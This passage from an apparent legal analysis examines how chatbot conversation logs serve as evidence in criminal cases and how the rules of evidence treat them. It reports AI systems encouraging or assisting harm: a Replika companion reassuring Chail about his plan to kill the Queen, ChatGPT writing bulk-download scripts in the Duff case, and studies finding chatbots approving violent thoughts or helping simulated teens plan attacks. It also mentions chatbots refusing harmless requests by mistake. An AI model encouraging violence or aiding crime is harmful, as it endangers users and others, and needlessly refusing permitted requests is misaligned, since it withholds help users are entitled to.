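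The replies to Schaefer might still have helped a judge decide how much blame he deserved. For instance, if ChatGPT had suggested that he own up and pay for the damage, and he had then asked how to avoid being caught, a judge could have taken that as a lack of remorse.

### What the user does after a refusal

A refusal is usually weaker evidence of the user's knowledge than a warning. Chatbots decline requests under their companies' rules, as ChatGPT did with Rinderknecht's disaster picture, and those rules forbid many legal requests. Models also refuse harmless requests by mistake. So a refusal doesn't show that the request was criminal, or that the user thought it was.

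A user's response to a refusal can reveal a good deal about his intent. Suppose a man asks how to get into a locked house, the chatbot refuses, and he writes back that he has lost the key to his own front door. He may be clearing up a misunderstanding, but if the house belongs to his former wife, the lie suggests that he understood why the chatbot refused and wanted the information enough to lie for it. Someone who reads only his prompts won't see the refusal, and may take the lie as a sign of innocence.

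If the man drops the subject after the refusal, the defence can argue that he was only curious. Taking the same question to several other chatbots would let the prosecution argue that he was planning something, and could also count against him at sentencing.

A refusal also matters for causation, mainly because a user who got no help from the chatbot can hardly claim that its help led him to the crime. He might be able to claim this if the chatbot helped him on the fourth attempt, but the earlier refusals would then help show how hard he had to push.

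### Information that either side can use

Replies that only answer a question are harder to interpret, because the same facts can help someone prevent harm or hide it. The prosecution of Darron Lee, a former NFL player, depends partly on how such replies are interpreted. He is accused of murdering his girlfriend, Gabriella Perpetuo, whom first responders found dead at a home near Chattanooga, Tennessee, on February 5, 2026. At a hearing in March, prosecutors displayed his conversations with ChatGPT, which had begun the day before she was found.

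In one prompt that AP quotes, Lee wrote that his fiancée had injured herself and "isnt waking or responding". In another, he asked what to tell a friend who was dealing with an unresponsive person and didn't want to call the police. ChatGPT offered wording for the friend, which it described as the safest approach that avoided "framing it as 'police trouble.'" In a further question, Lee wanted to know what physical signs someone would show after falling in a bathroom or shower.

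The longest published extract is in Law & Crime's *Meh, ice it*. Lee asked whether hitting something could leave wounds that looked like stab wounds. ChatGPT replied that a fall could do this, though usually only under specific conditions. It asked for details of the injuries and offered to help him judge whether they fitted a fall or needed urgent attention. When he mentioned that both her eyes were swollen, it replied that a fall could still cause this, but that this was now in "seek immediate help territory". Lee answered "Bet", slang for agreement, and added that there was blood all over the place. Prosecutors say he called 911 about 12 hours later.

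The district attorney, Coty Wamp, told the court that Lee had used ChatGPT as a "legal advisor" and had asked it "how you cover up a crime scene". The replies about falls partly support her reading. Lee later told deputies that Perpetuo may have fallen in the shower. His prompts show that he had considered this explanation before he called 911, and the replies show that ChatGPT had told him it might fit the wounds.

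The defence could argue that the exchange looks like ordinary first aid, because ChatGPT asked about depth, bleeding and pain, much as a nurse on a telephone line would. It could add that a man who only wanted to hide a killing would have little reason to ask what to do for an unresponsive woman. Lee's lawyer at the hearing, deputy public defender Mike Little, made a much weaker claim, saying, "Something happened but we don't know what happened."

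ChatGPT's advice to seek immediate help supports the defence by making the conversation look more like first aid. But it also hurts the defence, because if the prosecutors' timing is right, Lee waited half a day after reading it. The defence could then point to ChatGPT's tone. A few lines earlier it had offered him "no panic, just smart next steps", and it introduced the more serious advice with a suggestion to "pause the jokes for half a second". Someone who read that might not have realised how urgent the situation was. The remark about jokes also suggests that the conversation had been lighter earlier, in a part that the published extract doesn't include.

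None of this shows much about how Perpetuo was injured. The exchanges took place after she was hurt, and first-degree murder in Tennessee usually requires proof that the killer thought about the killing beforehand. A man might ask how to explain the wounds whether he had planned a killing or panicked after a fight.

The replies about falls seem more directly relevant to the charge of tampering with evidence, but prosecutors dropped that charge in June when a grand jury indicted Lee for murder. ESPN's *Ex-NFL linebacker Darron Lee indicted on murder charge* (2026) says they did so to focus on the more serious allegation. In July, Lee's new lawyer entered no plea, which the court treats as not guilty, according to WDEF's *Former District Attorney Neil Pinkston enters no plea* (2026).

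In a Sydney case, ChatGPT's answers about the law may matter more than the defendant's questions. Christopher Duff has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data. Police say someone accessed almost 9,000 sensitive documents on a New South Wales courts website in early 2025, and prosecutors allege that Duff had ChatGPT write scripts to download them in bulk. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Daniel McMahon, told the court there might be no dispute that Duff did some of this. McMahon suggested that the prosecution had to prove Duff knew his access was unauthorised, and that recklessness would not be enough.

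McMahon also said that Duff had asked ChatGPT whether "what was done was unauthorised", or a crime. The question by itself suggests doubt, which falls between innocence and knowledge. If ChatGPT replied that the access was unauthorised and Duff then downloaded more documents, the prosecution would have good evidence that he knew. If it replied that he was free to copy anything his login let him see, he would have some evidence of an honest mistake.

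Either argument could fail because of the timing. Prosecutors say that Duff asked ChatGPT for legal advice when the website blocked his login, before the police charged him. A reply he received after the last download can't show what he knew while he was downloading, although his reaction to it might. Surprise at learning that he had broken the law would help him a little.

The police prosecutor, Sergeant Andrew Maldigri, alleged that Duff had also sought "coaching" on what to say to the police, before a formal interview in which he declined to answer questions. Without reading the reply, one can't tell whether it helped him rehearse a false story, as the word suggests, or told him that he could stay silent, as many solicitors would have, which would not be evidence of guilt.

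ChatGPT had a role in writing the scripts, so its replies may have been the tool used in the alleged trespass. A script that repeats what a user could do by hand is fairly weak evidence that he knew he was trespassing. One that works around a block is much stronger evidence if he understood what it did, but a user who can't program may not have. In September 2026 the court adjourned the case for two weeks, with a longer hearing possible. McMahon estimated that the proposed exhibits ran to 10,000 pages or more.

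### Encouragement and the Windsor crossbow

The best-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a user dates from before ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the sovereign, so the chatbot's replies mattered only to his sentence. The judge set out several of them in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

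Chail joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on December 2 and made one called Sarai. Three days later he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On December 11 he said he would probably die, and the chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. When he asked on December 13 whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, it replied that it didn't think so. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. It replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

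Anyone who wanted to blame the chatbot could quote its reassurance of December 22. A psychiatrist who treated Chail believed that, in his lonely and suicidal state, he would have been particularly vulnerable to encouragement. Even the prosecution's psychiatrist thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have strengthened his intentions.

The dates limit that argument. Chail conceived the plan early in 2021, and applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the time he entered the castle grounds but had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. Since he had also thought of it before he used the chatbot, its replies can't have given him the idea, though they may have kept him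 to his plan.

The chatbot also seems to have helped stop him. Chail told the police that he was hiding in a perfect position when he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and that he then walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. A prosecutor or defence lawyer who collected only the encouraging replies would have missed the reply that, by Chail's account, led him to stop.

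The psychiatrists also used the exchanges to argue about Chail's state of mind. On December 18 he told the chatbot that it loved him because of its programming, and it replied that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it said that their love was real. The prosecution's psychiatrist took doubts like these as a sign that Chail knew he was talking to software. Hilliard preferred another doctor's view that Chail sometimes tested reality but didn't accept the results.

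Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence. Before taking account of the guilty pleas, he reduced each of the three sentences by about a sixth because of Chail's mental disorder. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. It counted indirectly, since he described as a delusion Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app.

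Chail's illness also shows why his recollection could not have replaced the log. He had heard a female voice outside the app and believed the voice and the chatbot were the same person. In his journal he wrote that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle. Without the app's record, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had written that or he had imagined it. Hilliard's remarks don't resolve this. They also quote Chail's message of December 17, "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family," but not the chatbot's reply, which is the first one to check for signs that it encouraged him.

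### Why encouragement by a chatbot is not entrapment

A user in Chail's position might say that the chatbot entrapped him, but in law entrapment concerns what the state does. In US federal courts, a defendant who claims entrapment must point to a government agent who induced the crime, and the prosecution can defeat the claim by proving that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents had written to him under false names for more than two years. English courts don't treat entrapment as a defence, but they can halt a prosecution if the police lured the defendant into the crime, as the House of Lords held in *Looseley* (2001).

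In both countries, the main concern is that the state should not create crimes in order to punish them. A private company's chatbot that encourages a user doesn't raise this concern, just as a reckless friend wouldn't. The company also wouldn't become an agent of the police merely because it sometimes reports users to them. This could change if the police ran the chatbot themselves or asked a provider to keep a suspect talking. A court would then want to know who first mentioned the crime, which the user's prompts alone might not show.

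American law has a related doctrine called "entrapment by estoppel", which can excuse a person who broke the law because a government official had told him that his conduct was legal. A reply from ChatGPT would not qualify, so the doctrine wouldn't help someone in Duff's position even if American law applied to him. A resident would have a better argument if a chatbot on his city's own website wrongly told him that something was legal, though a court would first have to decide whether the chatbot's answer counted as the city's.

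If a reply fed a delusion, it could also be part of the evidence for a defence of insanity, or for conviction of a lesser offence where the law allows that because of a mental disorder. If a reply convinced the user of something false, such as that a gun was unloaded, he may not have intended the result. Duress, which excuses people who commit some crimes under threat, seems much less promising because it ordinarily requires a threat of death or serious injury, not just persuasion.

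Judges have more discretion at sentencing. English guidelines treat coercion or exploitation by others as a reason for a lower sentence, although they were presumably written with people in mind. A defendant's case would be strongest if the model had suggested violence first, or had made a vague plan more violent or more urgent, and if he was young, ill or isolated at the time. To show the model's influence, his lawyer would need to compare the plan before and after the replies. Chail's lawyers couldn't have shown that the chatbot chose his weapon, but they could point to its reassurance about going earlier.

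Prosecutors would often answer that the user got the reply he was looking for. People can tell a chatbot to play a character who agrees with them, or regenerate an answer until they like it. If a user rejected four discouraging replies and kept an encouraging fifth, the fifth is better evidence of his determination than of the model's influence, and the rejected replies would matter as much as the one he kept.

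A finding that the chatbot behaved badly would not automatically help the user either. When one person encourages another to kill, the law can hold both fully responsible, and courts generally treat a sane adult's decision to pull a trigger as his own, regardless of who advised him. This matters even where officials condemn the chatbot's replies, as Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, did after the Florida State University shooting. He said that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

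### What studies of chatbots can say about one defendant

A lawyer might try to use research on how often chatbots encourage violence, on average, to fill in for a missing reply. The most relevant numbers come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained chat logs, some through a support group, from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages from users and chatbots. The researchers created 28 labels, such as "user expresses violent thoughts" and "chatbot discourages violence", and had a language model apply them.

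Two of the researchers then read all 133 messages that the model had labelled as violent thoughts and confirmed 82. Within the next few messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 59.6 percent of the time, discouraged violence 16.7 percent of the time and encouraged the violent thoughts 33.3 percent of the time. One sentence of the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement or help with violence, but the introduction and the figure both give a third, so the 17 percent is probably an error.

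Even the third is only approximate, because the researchers relied largely on the language model to label the chatbot's replies, whereas they checked the users' violent messages one by one. In a sample covering all 28 labels, the model's labels matched those of most of the human readers 77.9 percent of the time.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a more artificial test with CNN. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten popular chatbots questions containing hints, such as racist remarks, that the boy might be planning an attack. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the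 user in 76 percent. Gizmodo described the findings as striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

These results can't be combined into a single rate. The campaign group mostly counted replies in which the chatbot helped by supplying information, whereas Moore and colleagues also counted approval of a violent thought. The fictional boys asked scripted questions, but the people in the logs had often been talking to a chatbot for months. In addition, 81 percent of the logged conversations were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

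Newer models may reply differently to the same conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and compared the new replies with the original ones. The current models still showed behaviour associated with the spirals. A lawyer could run the same test on a defendant's own history, but the result would show how a different model replies now, not what the defendant read.

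Both studies are good evidence against assuming that any chatbot would have told the defendant to stop. A juror might assume this, and a prosecutor might encourage it. If a defendant says that a chatbot approved of his plan, a court has no reason to dismiss the claim as absurd just because the company forbids such replies.

The figures from Moore's study can't show that a chatbot approved of a particular defendant's plan. Even if the rate among the study's users applied to him, he would probably have received no encouragement. There is no particular reason to think it applies, since those users were in the study because something had gone wrong. The 82 violent messages came from at most 19 people, and perhaps mostly from a few of them, so one very compliant conversation could have raised the average considerably.

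The percentages also don't show whether encouragement made anyone more violent. Testing that would have required following similar users who received different replies. Users surely influenced some of the replies themselves, since a chatbot tends to adapt to what the user types.

Moore and colleagues quote one message in which a user expressed violent thoughts: "She told me to kill them I will try. In a while." "She" may be the chatbot, another person or a voice the user heard. If the chatbot wrote something like that, it could reduce the user's blame. If it had urged the user not to, the user would look either much more determined or much more ill. An average can't show which of these happened, but the replies just before the message might.

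## Whether a court may hear the replies

Even if a reply has survived and one side has obtained it, it must satisfy the rules of evidence before a jury can read it. US federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied with changes. These rules fit a chatbot's replies better than one might expect, given that their drafters had people, documents and fairly simple machines in mind.

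The Palisades fire case provides a short example. Soon after midnight on January 1, 2025, while he was on the phone to 911, Jonathan Rinderknecht typed a question to ChatGPT about fault for a fire lit by cigarettes. An agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) later set out the grounds for arresting him in ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025). The complaint quotes the question in full, including a typing error. In parentheses, it quotes only one word of ChatGPT's reply, "Yes," and mentions that an explanation followed.

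### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. The question to ChatGPT is clearly relevant, because prosecutors saw it as part of a false alibi. The reply is less obviously relevant, because the prosecutors' theory is about as plausible whatever ChatGPT answered.

The missing explanation could still be relevant to what he did next. If ChatGPT advised anyone in that position to call for help and stay nearby, prosecutors could point out that he drove away about three minutes later. The defence could answer that he turned round when he saw the fire engines and followed them back.

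Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweighs its value. Prejudice is unfair when it tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as dislike of the defendant. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it damages one side's case. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, a judge should let jurors see the evidence when the two are close.

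The main danger with the cigarette exchange is that it could confuse jurors, because "Yes" looks like an answer to the question they have to decide. A juror who trusts ChatGPT might take it as an opinion that Rinderknecht was at fault, although ChatGPT had no information about how the fire had started. A judge would probably tell jurors to treat the reply only as something Rinderknecht had read. Rule 105 requires such an instruction on request when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not for another.

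### Proving that the reply is genuine

Rule 901 requires the side offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that side says it is. For a reply, the jury must be able to find that ChatGPT displayed these words to this user at this time. The side offering it doesn't have to show that the words were true or that ChatGPT is generally reliable. The cigarette exchange is unusually easy to authenticate because Rinderknecht made a three-minute recording of his phone's screen while he called 911 and typed the question.

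Since 2017, two further rules have let the parties do much of this with written certificates instead of witnesses. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person, such as an OpenAI employee, certify that a record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) lets a forensic examiner certify that a copy of a phone's data matches the original, usually by comparing hash values. A hash value is a short code computed from a whole file, and changing a single character will almost certainly change the code. The side relying on a certificate must notify the other side so that it has a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

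A certificate can't prove who was typing. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a certificate from Facebook could show that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but that prosecutors needed other evidence that the defendant had written his side of the chats, of which they had plenty. OpenAI could certify a log in the same way, but prosecutors would still have to show that the defendant was the one using the account.

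A record also does not have to be complete to be authentic. In *United States v. Tank* (2000), prosecutors offered internet chat room logs from which a participant had deleted the nonsexual conversations and the date and time stamps. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld their admission, reasoning that the deletions affected only how much weight the jury should give the logs. The Palisades prosecutors' *Trial Memorandum* (Williams, O'Brien and Kim, 2026) cited *Tank* before the first trial. A defendant who objects that the replies are missing will therefore get little help from the authentication rules.

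Chatbot logs also raise a question of authorship that ordinary text messages don't. In its complaint, ATF attributes to Rinderknecht a July 11, 2024 prompt for "a dystopian painting divided into distinct parts that blend together seamlessly". Newsday (2026) reports that the prosecutor showed jurors a prompt in a much looser style at trial: "So on the far left, we're going to have a burning forest". Both prompts describe people running from a burning forest on the left of the picture. Rinderknecht may have written both, since he asked for the images and then for changes to them.

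But ChatGPT at that time often rewrote a request for a picture as a longer, more polished description before generating the image, so it could conceivably have written the smoother text. If so, presenting that text to a jury as the defendant's own words would be misleading. The full log should show who wrote it, because it labels each message as the user's or the model's.

### Hearsay when no person made the statement

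Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that someone offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(A), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. Prosecutors can therefore use a defendant's prompts against him, and he has little basis for objecting that he couldn't cross-examine himself.

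A defendant cannot use this rule to offer his own prompts. If Rinderknecht had typed that he had dropped a cigarette, his lawyer could not simply have offered the prompt to prove it. Rule 803(3) would have let in a statement about how he felt at the time, such as that he was lonely or frightened, but generally not one about something that had already happened. Williams and colleagues listed both rules among their answers to hearsay objections.

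A reply usually isn't hearsay, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts. The Ninth Circuit applied this to software in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors answered with a satellite image on which Google Earth had marked the coordinates an agent had recorded. The court said a marker placed and labelled by a person would have been hearsay, but this one wasn't, because the program had placed it automatically. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI wrote the "Yes" that Rinderknecht received or knew that he had asked a question.

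The people who wrote the text ChatGPT learned from, and those who trained it to answer in certain ways, asserted nothing about a fire in Los Angeles, and cross-examining them would not reveal whether this answer was right. Someone could still object to comparing ChatGPT with a marker on a map, because people shaped its replies and the replies read like claims about the world. But the main concern is that the reply may be unreliable, and courts have other rules for that. The objection is stronger when a reply repeats what a particular person said. If a user uploads his girlfriend's message and ChatGPT summarizes it, the summary may contain her hearsay.

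This difficulty doesn't arise in most criminal cases, because the lawyer offering the reply isn't trying to prove that it was true. In the Seoul murder case, ChatGPT's warning about sleeping pills mattered because Kim So-young had read it. Even if the warning had been medically wrong, it would have shown that she had reason to expect a death. An American judge could admit a doctor's email for the same purpose, which lawyers call showing a statement's effect on the reader. The defence can do this too. If a chatbot wrongly told a man that his plan was legal, he could offer the reply to show what he believed. Under the hearsay rules, a defendant may therefore find it easier to introduce the chatbot's replies than his own messages.

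### When the user agrees with a reply

Sometimes a prosecutor will want to use a reply for more than its effect on the user. Rule 801(d)(2)(B) covers a statement that a party "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true". If one man says "you started it" and another answers "I did", the second man has adopted the accusation. Suppose ChatGPT writes, "So you were holding the lighter when the grass caught," and the user answers "yes". The "yes" is the user's own statement, and ChatGPT's sentence shows what he was agreeing to.

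The prosecutor may not need the adoption rule, because the model's sentence was not a person's statement and so was not hearsay. But without proof of adoption, the sentence is only a guess by software, and jurors should not treat it as evidence about the lighter. So in practice the judge would need to ask whether a reasonable juror could find that the user had read the sentence, understood it and agreed with it.

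Most agreement with chatbots is vaguer than this. Darron Lee answered "Bet" when ChatGPT told him that a fall could still explain his girlfriend's swollen eyes but that she now needed immediate help. He might have been agreeing about the fall, the need for help or both, or just keeping the conversation going. Tennessee, where he faces trial, has an adoption rule much like the federal one. A prosecutor would struggle to show from the published extract that he had adopted any particular claim, though "Bet" is better evidence that he had read the advice.

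Courts sometimes treat a person's silence as adopting an accusation made to his face, if he would naturally have denied it. That reasoning applies poorly to chatbots, because people skim long replies and few feel any need to correct software that has misunderstood them. A user adopts a reply much more clearly when he copies it and sends it to someone else under his own name. If a suspect pasted a chatbot's account of an accident into a message to the police, a court would have little difficulty treating the account as his, even though the chatbot wrote it.

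### The completeness rule

Either side can offer a reply that is relevant, genuine and not hearsay. Rule 106, the completeness rule, applies when one side has already used part of the conversation and left the jury with a false impression. If a party introduces all or part of a statement, an adverse party may require it to introduce, at that time, any other part or any other statement "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

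Only the opposing party can invoke the rule, so a prosecutor who chose the excerpt can't invoke it to add favourable passages later. The timing matters a good deal to a defendant because jurors see the missing part next to the excerpt, during the prosecution's case, before their first impression has had days to settle. The defendant can also have the missing part admitted without testifying, and so avoids cross-examination.

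Fairness doesn't require a court to admit the whole log. In *United States v. Velasco* (1992), the federal appeals court in Chicago considered whether the omitted part explains the excerpt, puts it in context, avoids misleading the jury and helps jurors understand the evidence fairly and impartially. A passage that only makes the defendant more sympathetic will normally fail this test.

Rinderknecht's exchanges show that whether jurors need to see a reply depends on what the excerpt is used to argue. If prosecutors had shown jurors only his remark "That's the reality", fairness would plainly have required showing them the refusal he was answering. The need for the explanation after "Yes" is less clear. If prosecutors said only that he had asked the question to leave misleading evidence, a judge could reasonably decide that the explanation added nothing. But if they told jurors that ChatGPT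 had warned him he was responsible and that he then drove off, the defence should be able to require that jurors see the text of the warning.

Until December 2023, a court could agree with a defendant that fairness required admitting the rest of a statement and still exclude it as hearsay. In *United States v. Ortega* (2000), an officer told the jury about the incriminating parts of a man's confession. The Ninth Circuit said that the parts in his favour would have been hearsay even if the completeness rule had applied. The federal appeals court in Washington had taken the opposite view in *United States v. Sutton* (1986), reasoning that the rule could hardly serve its purpose if the side that presented a misleading excerpt could keep out the parts that corrected it.

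The 2023 amendment adopted the *Sutton* view, so an adverse party may now complete a statement over a hearsay objection. It also extended the rule from writings and recordings to unrecorded spoken statements. Replies usually weren't hearsay anyway, so the hearsay change mainly helps defendants introduce more of their own prompts. Suppose prosecutors show that a man asked how investigators find a body, but a minute earlier he had typed that he was writing a detective story. Under *Ortega*, a judge might have excluded the earlier prompt as hearsay. Today its admission depends on whether leaving it out would mislead the jury, and jurors who see it could still conclude that he was lying about the story.

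It seems unsettled whether the amended Rule 106 covers a chatbot's replies. The old rule covered any "writing", which includes a reply, but the new one refers only to a "statement". A prosecutor could argue that a statement must come from a person, as in the hearsay rule, and that Rule 106 therefore no longer covers a chatbot's words. The argument is weak, because the definition in Rule 801 applies only to the hearsay rules, and the amendment's drafters meant to widen Rule 106. A judge who accepted the argument could still let the defence introduce the reply straight away, using the general power under Rule 611 to control the order of evidence.

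### Wider and narrower rules in the states

Most murder and assault cases are in state courts, where the completeness rule varies. Texas has one of the widest versions. Its Rule 107 covers conversations, among other things. If a party introduces part of a conversation, the opponent may go into any other part on the same subject and introduce other material needed to explain the excerpt. A chat log easily counts as a conversation, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a machine can make a statement.

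Massachusetts courts are stricter. According to the guide to evidence that the state's judges use, the missing part must be on the same subject, belong to the same conversation and be necessary to understand what the jury has already seen. The second condition could be hard to apply to chatbots. Apps divide chats into threads, but a user may return to a thread after a month or continue the same discussion in a new one. If the chatbot's memory carries facts from one thread to another, a reply may depend on a conversation that a judge would count as separate.

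New York has no evidence code, so its courts rely on earlier decisions. In *People v. Dlugash* (1977), the state's highest court said that when prosecutors offer a defendant's admission, he is entitled to have all of it before the jury, including the parts that favour him, though jurors need not believe those parts. This rule covers the defendant's own words, and an AI model's reply isn't obviously part of his admission. His lawyer would have to argue that the admission makes no sense without the reply, which will be true of only some prompts.

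### When nobody kept the reply

Rule 106 can bring in only what still exists, in a record or in a witness's memory. Since 2023 it has covered unrecorded speech, so a witness who remembers the missing part of a statement can supply it. Rule 1004 allows other evidence of a writing's contents when the original is lost, unless the side offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith. An officer who read the reply on the phone could therefore describe it. The defendant could too, but he would have to give up his right not to testify, and jurors might doubt his memory of a reply that helps him.

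If the prompt is misleading because it can't be understood without the lost reply, the judge can also exclude it under Rule 403 or tell jurors that a reply existed and is no longer available. *Tank* suggests that many judges will prefer to admit the prompt alone and let the lawyers argue about the missing reply. Both sides will often be speculating, since neither can say what the reply contained.

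### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have proposed Rule 707, which would apply to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would govern the same evidence coming from a witness, the party offering it would have to meet that rule's standard for expert testimony. The standard requires, among other things, sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

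The advisory committee on the evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek publication of the draft, and the Justice Department cast the vote against. The draft was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, but as of December 2026 it isn't in force. The Supreme Court must send a new rule to Congress by May 1 of the year it takes effect, and the rule can't take effect before December 1 of that year, so the earliest possible date is now December 1, 2027.

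Even then, the rule should not apply to a reply that a party offers only to show what the user read. If a witness testified that a friend had told Kim the pills could kill, he would be reporting a conversation, not giving an expert opinion, so Rule 702 would not apply to him. The same is true of a log of what ChatGPT told her. A court should not demand proof of ChatGPT's medical reliability before admitting the warning for that purpose, because its reliability is not at issue.

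Rule 707 would matter if a party wanted jurors to accept a machine's output as accurate. A prosecutor who asked a chatbot to work out from photographs where a fire had started, and offered its answer as proof, would need to show that the method was reliable. A defence lawyer might also have to satisfy the rule if she entered her client's conversation into a model a thousand times and offered the results, without an expert, to show how the system normally behaved. Rule 707 could therefore apply to a chatbot's replies about the evidence but not to its replies to the defendant, even in the same trial.

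### Computer evidence in England and Wales

English law makes much the same distinction. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines a hearsay statement as a representation made by a person. Under section 129, if the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, a party can't use the output to prove a fact without also proving that the information was accurate. Almost anything ChatGPT writes about the world depends on what people wrote in its training data, and nobody could prove that all of it was accurate. But section 129 shouldn't stop a party from using a reply to show what the defendant had read.

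English courts require less proof that a computer was working. They presume that it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a party offering a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been operating properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement. The presumption drew heavy criticism after the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches, largely because of faulty figures from the Horizon accounting system. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

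The presumption would help to show that the log recorded a chatbot's replies correctly, but it should not help to show that the replies were true, since a chatbot can give a false answer while working normally.

English courts also protect defendants against selective quotation. The House of Lords confirmed in *R v Sharp* (1988) that when a defendant's statement partly incriminates and partly excuses him, the whole statement goes to the jury. As in New York, a chatbot's reply is not obviously part of the defendant's statement.

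### The Palisades fire trials

Many of these rules applied in the prosecution of Rinderknecht, where Judge Anne Hwang ruled partly for each side. A grand jury indicted him on October 15, 2025, on three counts, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jonathan Rinderknecht* (2026) lists as destroying property by fire, arson affecting property used in interstate commerce, and setting timber afire. The government said that he lit a brush fire on January 1, 2025, which smouldered underground for six days before winds revived it as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people.

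His lawyer, Steve Haney, first challenged how investigators had obtained the evidence. On April 15, 2026, the court refused to suppress what they had found under their search warrants, including ChatGPT images of a burning city on his phone (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). Hwang's decision to keep such images from the jury came on May 20. The two rulings are consistent because the first concerned the legality of the search and the second concerned the images' effect on jurors.

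Haney objected that the images were prejudicial and that prosecutors had taken them out of context, according to Associated Press (2026). If context had been the only problem, Hwang could have let the defence add the surrounding exchanges, so excluding the images makes more sense as a response to the pictures themselves. ATF's complaint had reproduced one of them in full but cut the reply about cigarettes to a single word, so it showed most completely the part of ChatGPT's output most likely to inflame a reader.

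At the same hearing, Hwang barred the defence from presenting testimony that the January 1 fire was visibly smouldering when firefighters left it, because she considered the testimony irrelevant to the charges and likely to confuse the jury.

Haney also objected more broadly, telling Levenson that ChatGPT logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene". This is true, but it is a weak argument for excluding them. Prosecutors rarely have a confession, and Rule 401 requires only that evidence make some relevant fact a little more likely. A man's anger at the rich could make it slightly more likely that he would start a fire above a wealthy neighbourhood. Haney's phrase is better as an argument to jurors about how little the logs prove, and he seems to have had some success using it that way.

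Hwang excluded one of Rinderknecht's own prompts, a remark about burning a Bible, from the first trial. The hearsay rule did not bar it, because the words were his own. But under Rule 404, prosecutors may not use a person's other acts to suggest that he is the sort of person who would commit the crime, though they may use them for another purpose, such as proving motive. Hwang ruled before the trial that the Bible burning, and a later threat to burn down his sister's house, were prejudicial. So the existing rules kept the first jury from hearing a remark that Nils Gilman would have protected with a new privilege. Investigators still saw it, and the public could read it in the complaint.

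The jury still heard a good deal from the logs. According to Luciano-Adams, Michael Montevidoni, the investigator who reviewed the more than 8,000 interactions, testified that the grievances in them grew more intense during 2024 and that Rinderknecht had asked for dozens of images of rich people enjoying themselves amid suffering.

Some of this evidence was weak even for showing motive, state of mind or intent, the only purposes for which Hwang had allowed it. Montevidoni described prompts in which Rinderknecht asked for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill him. He wrote them in the summer of 2025, about half a year after the fire, when he already knew that investigators had searched his devices. Threats from July may reflect anger he had long held, or anger that had grown since January.

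No jury could read 8,000 exchanges, so somebody had to select and describe them. Rule 1006 allows a summary of records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, if the other side can inspect the originals. The full log therefore matters even when jurors see little of it. Without the replies, the defence could check an agent's count of the prompts but often could not tell whether he had understood them.

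Haney tried to use the size of the log to his advantage. On June 11 he got Montevidoni to agree that investigators had found no searches about arson or about which device would best start a fire. The prosecutor, Mark Williams, argued that this had "opened the door" to the excluded evidence, because jurors would now believe that Rinderknecht had never shown any interest in setting fires. Courts use this doctrine, much like the completeness rule, to correct a false impression that the other side has created.

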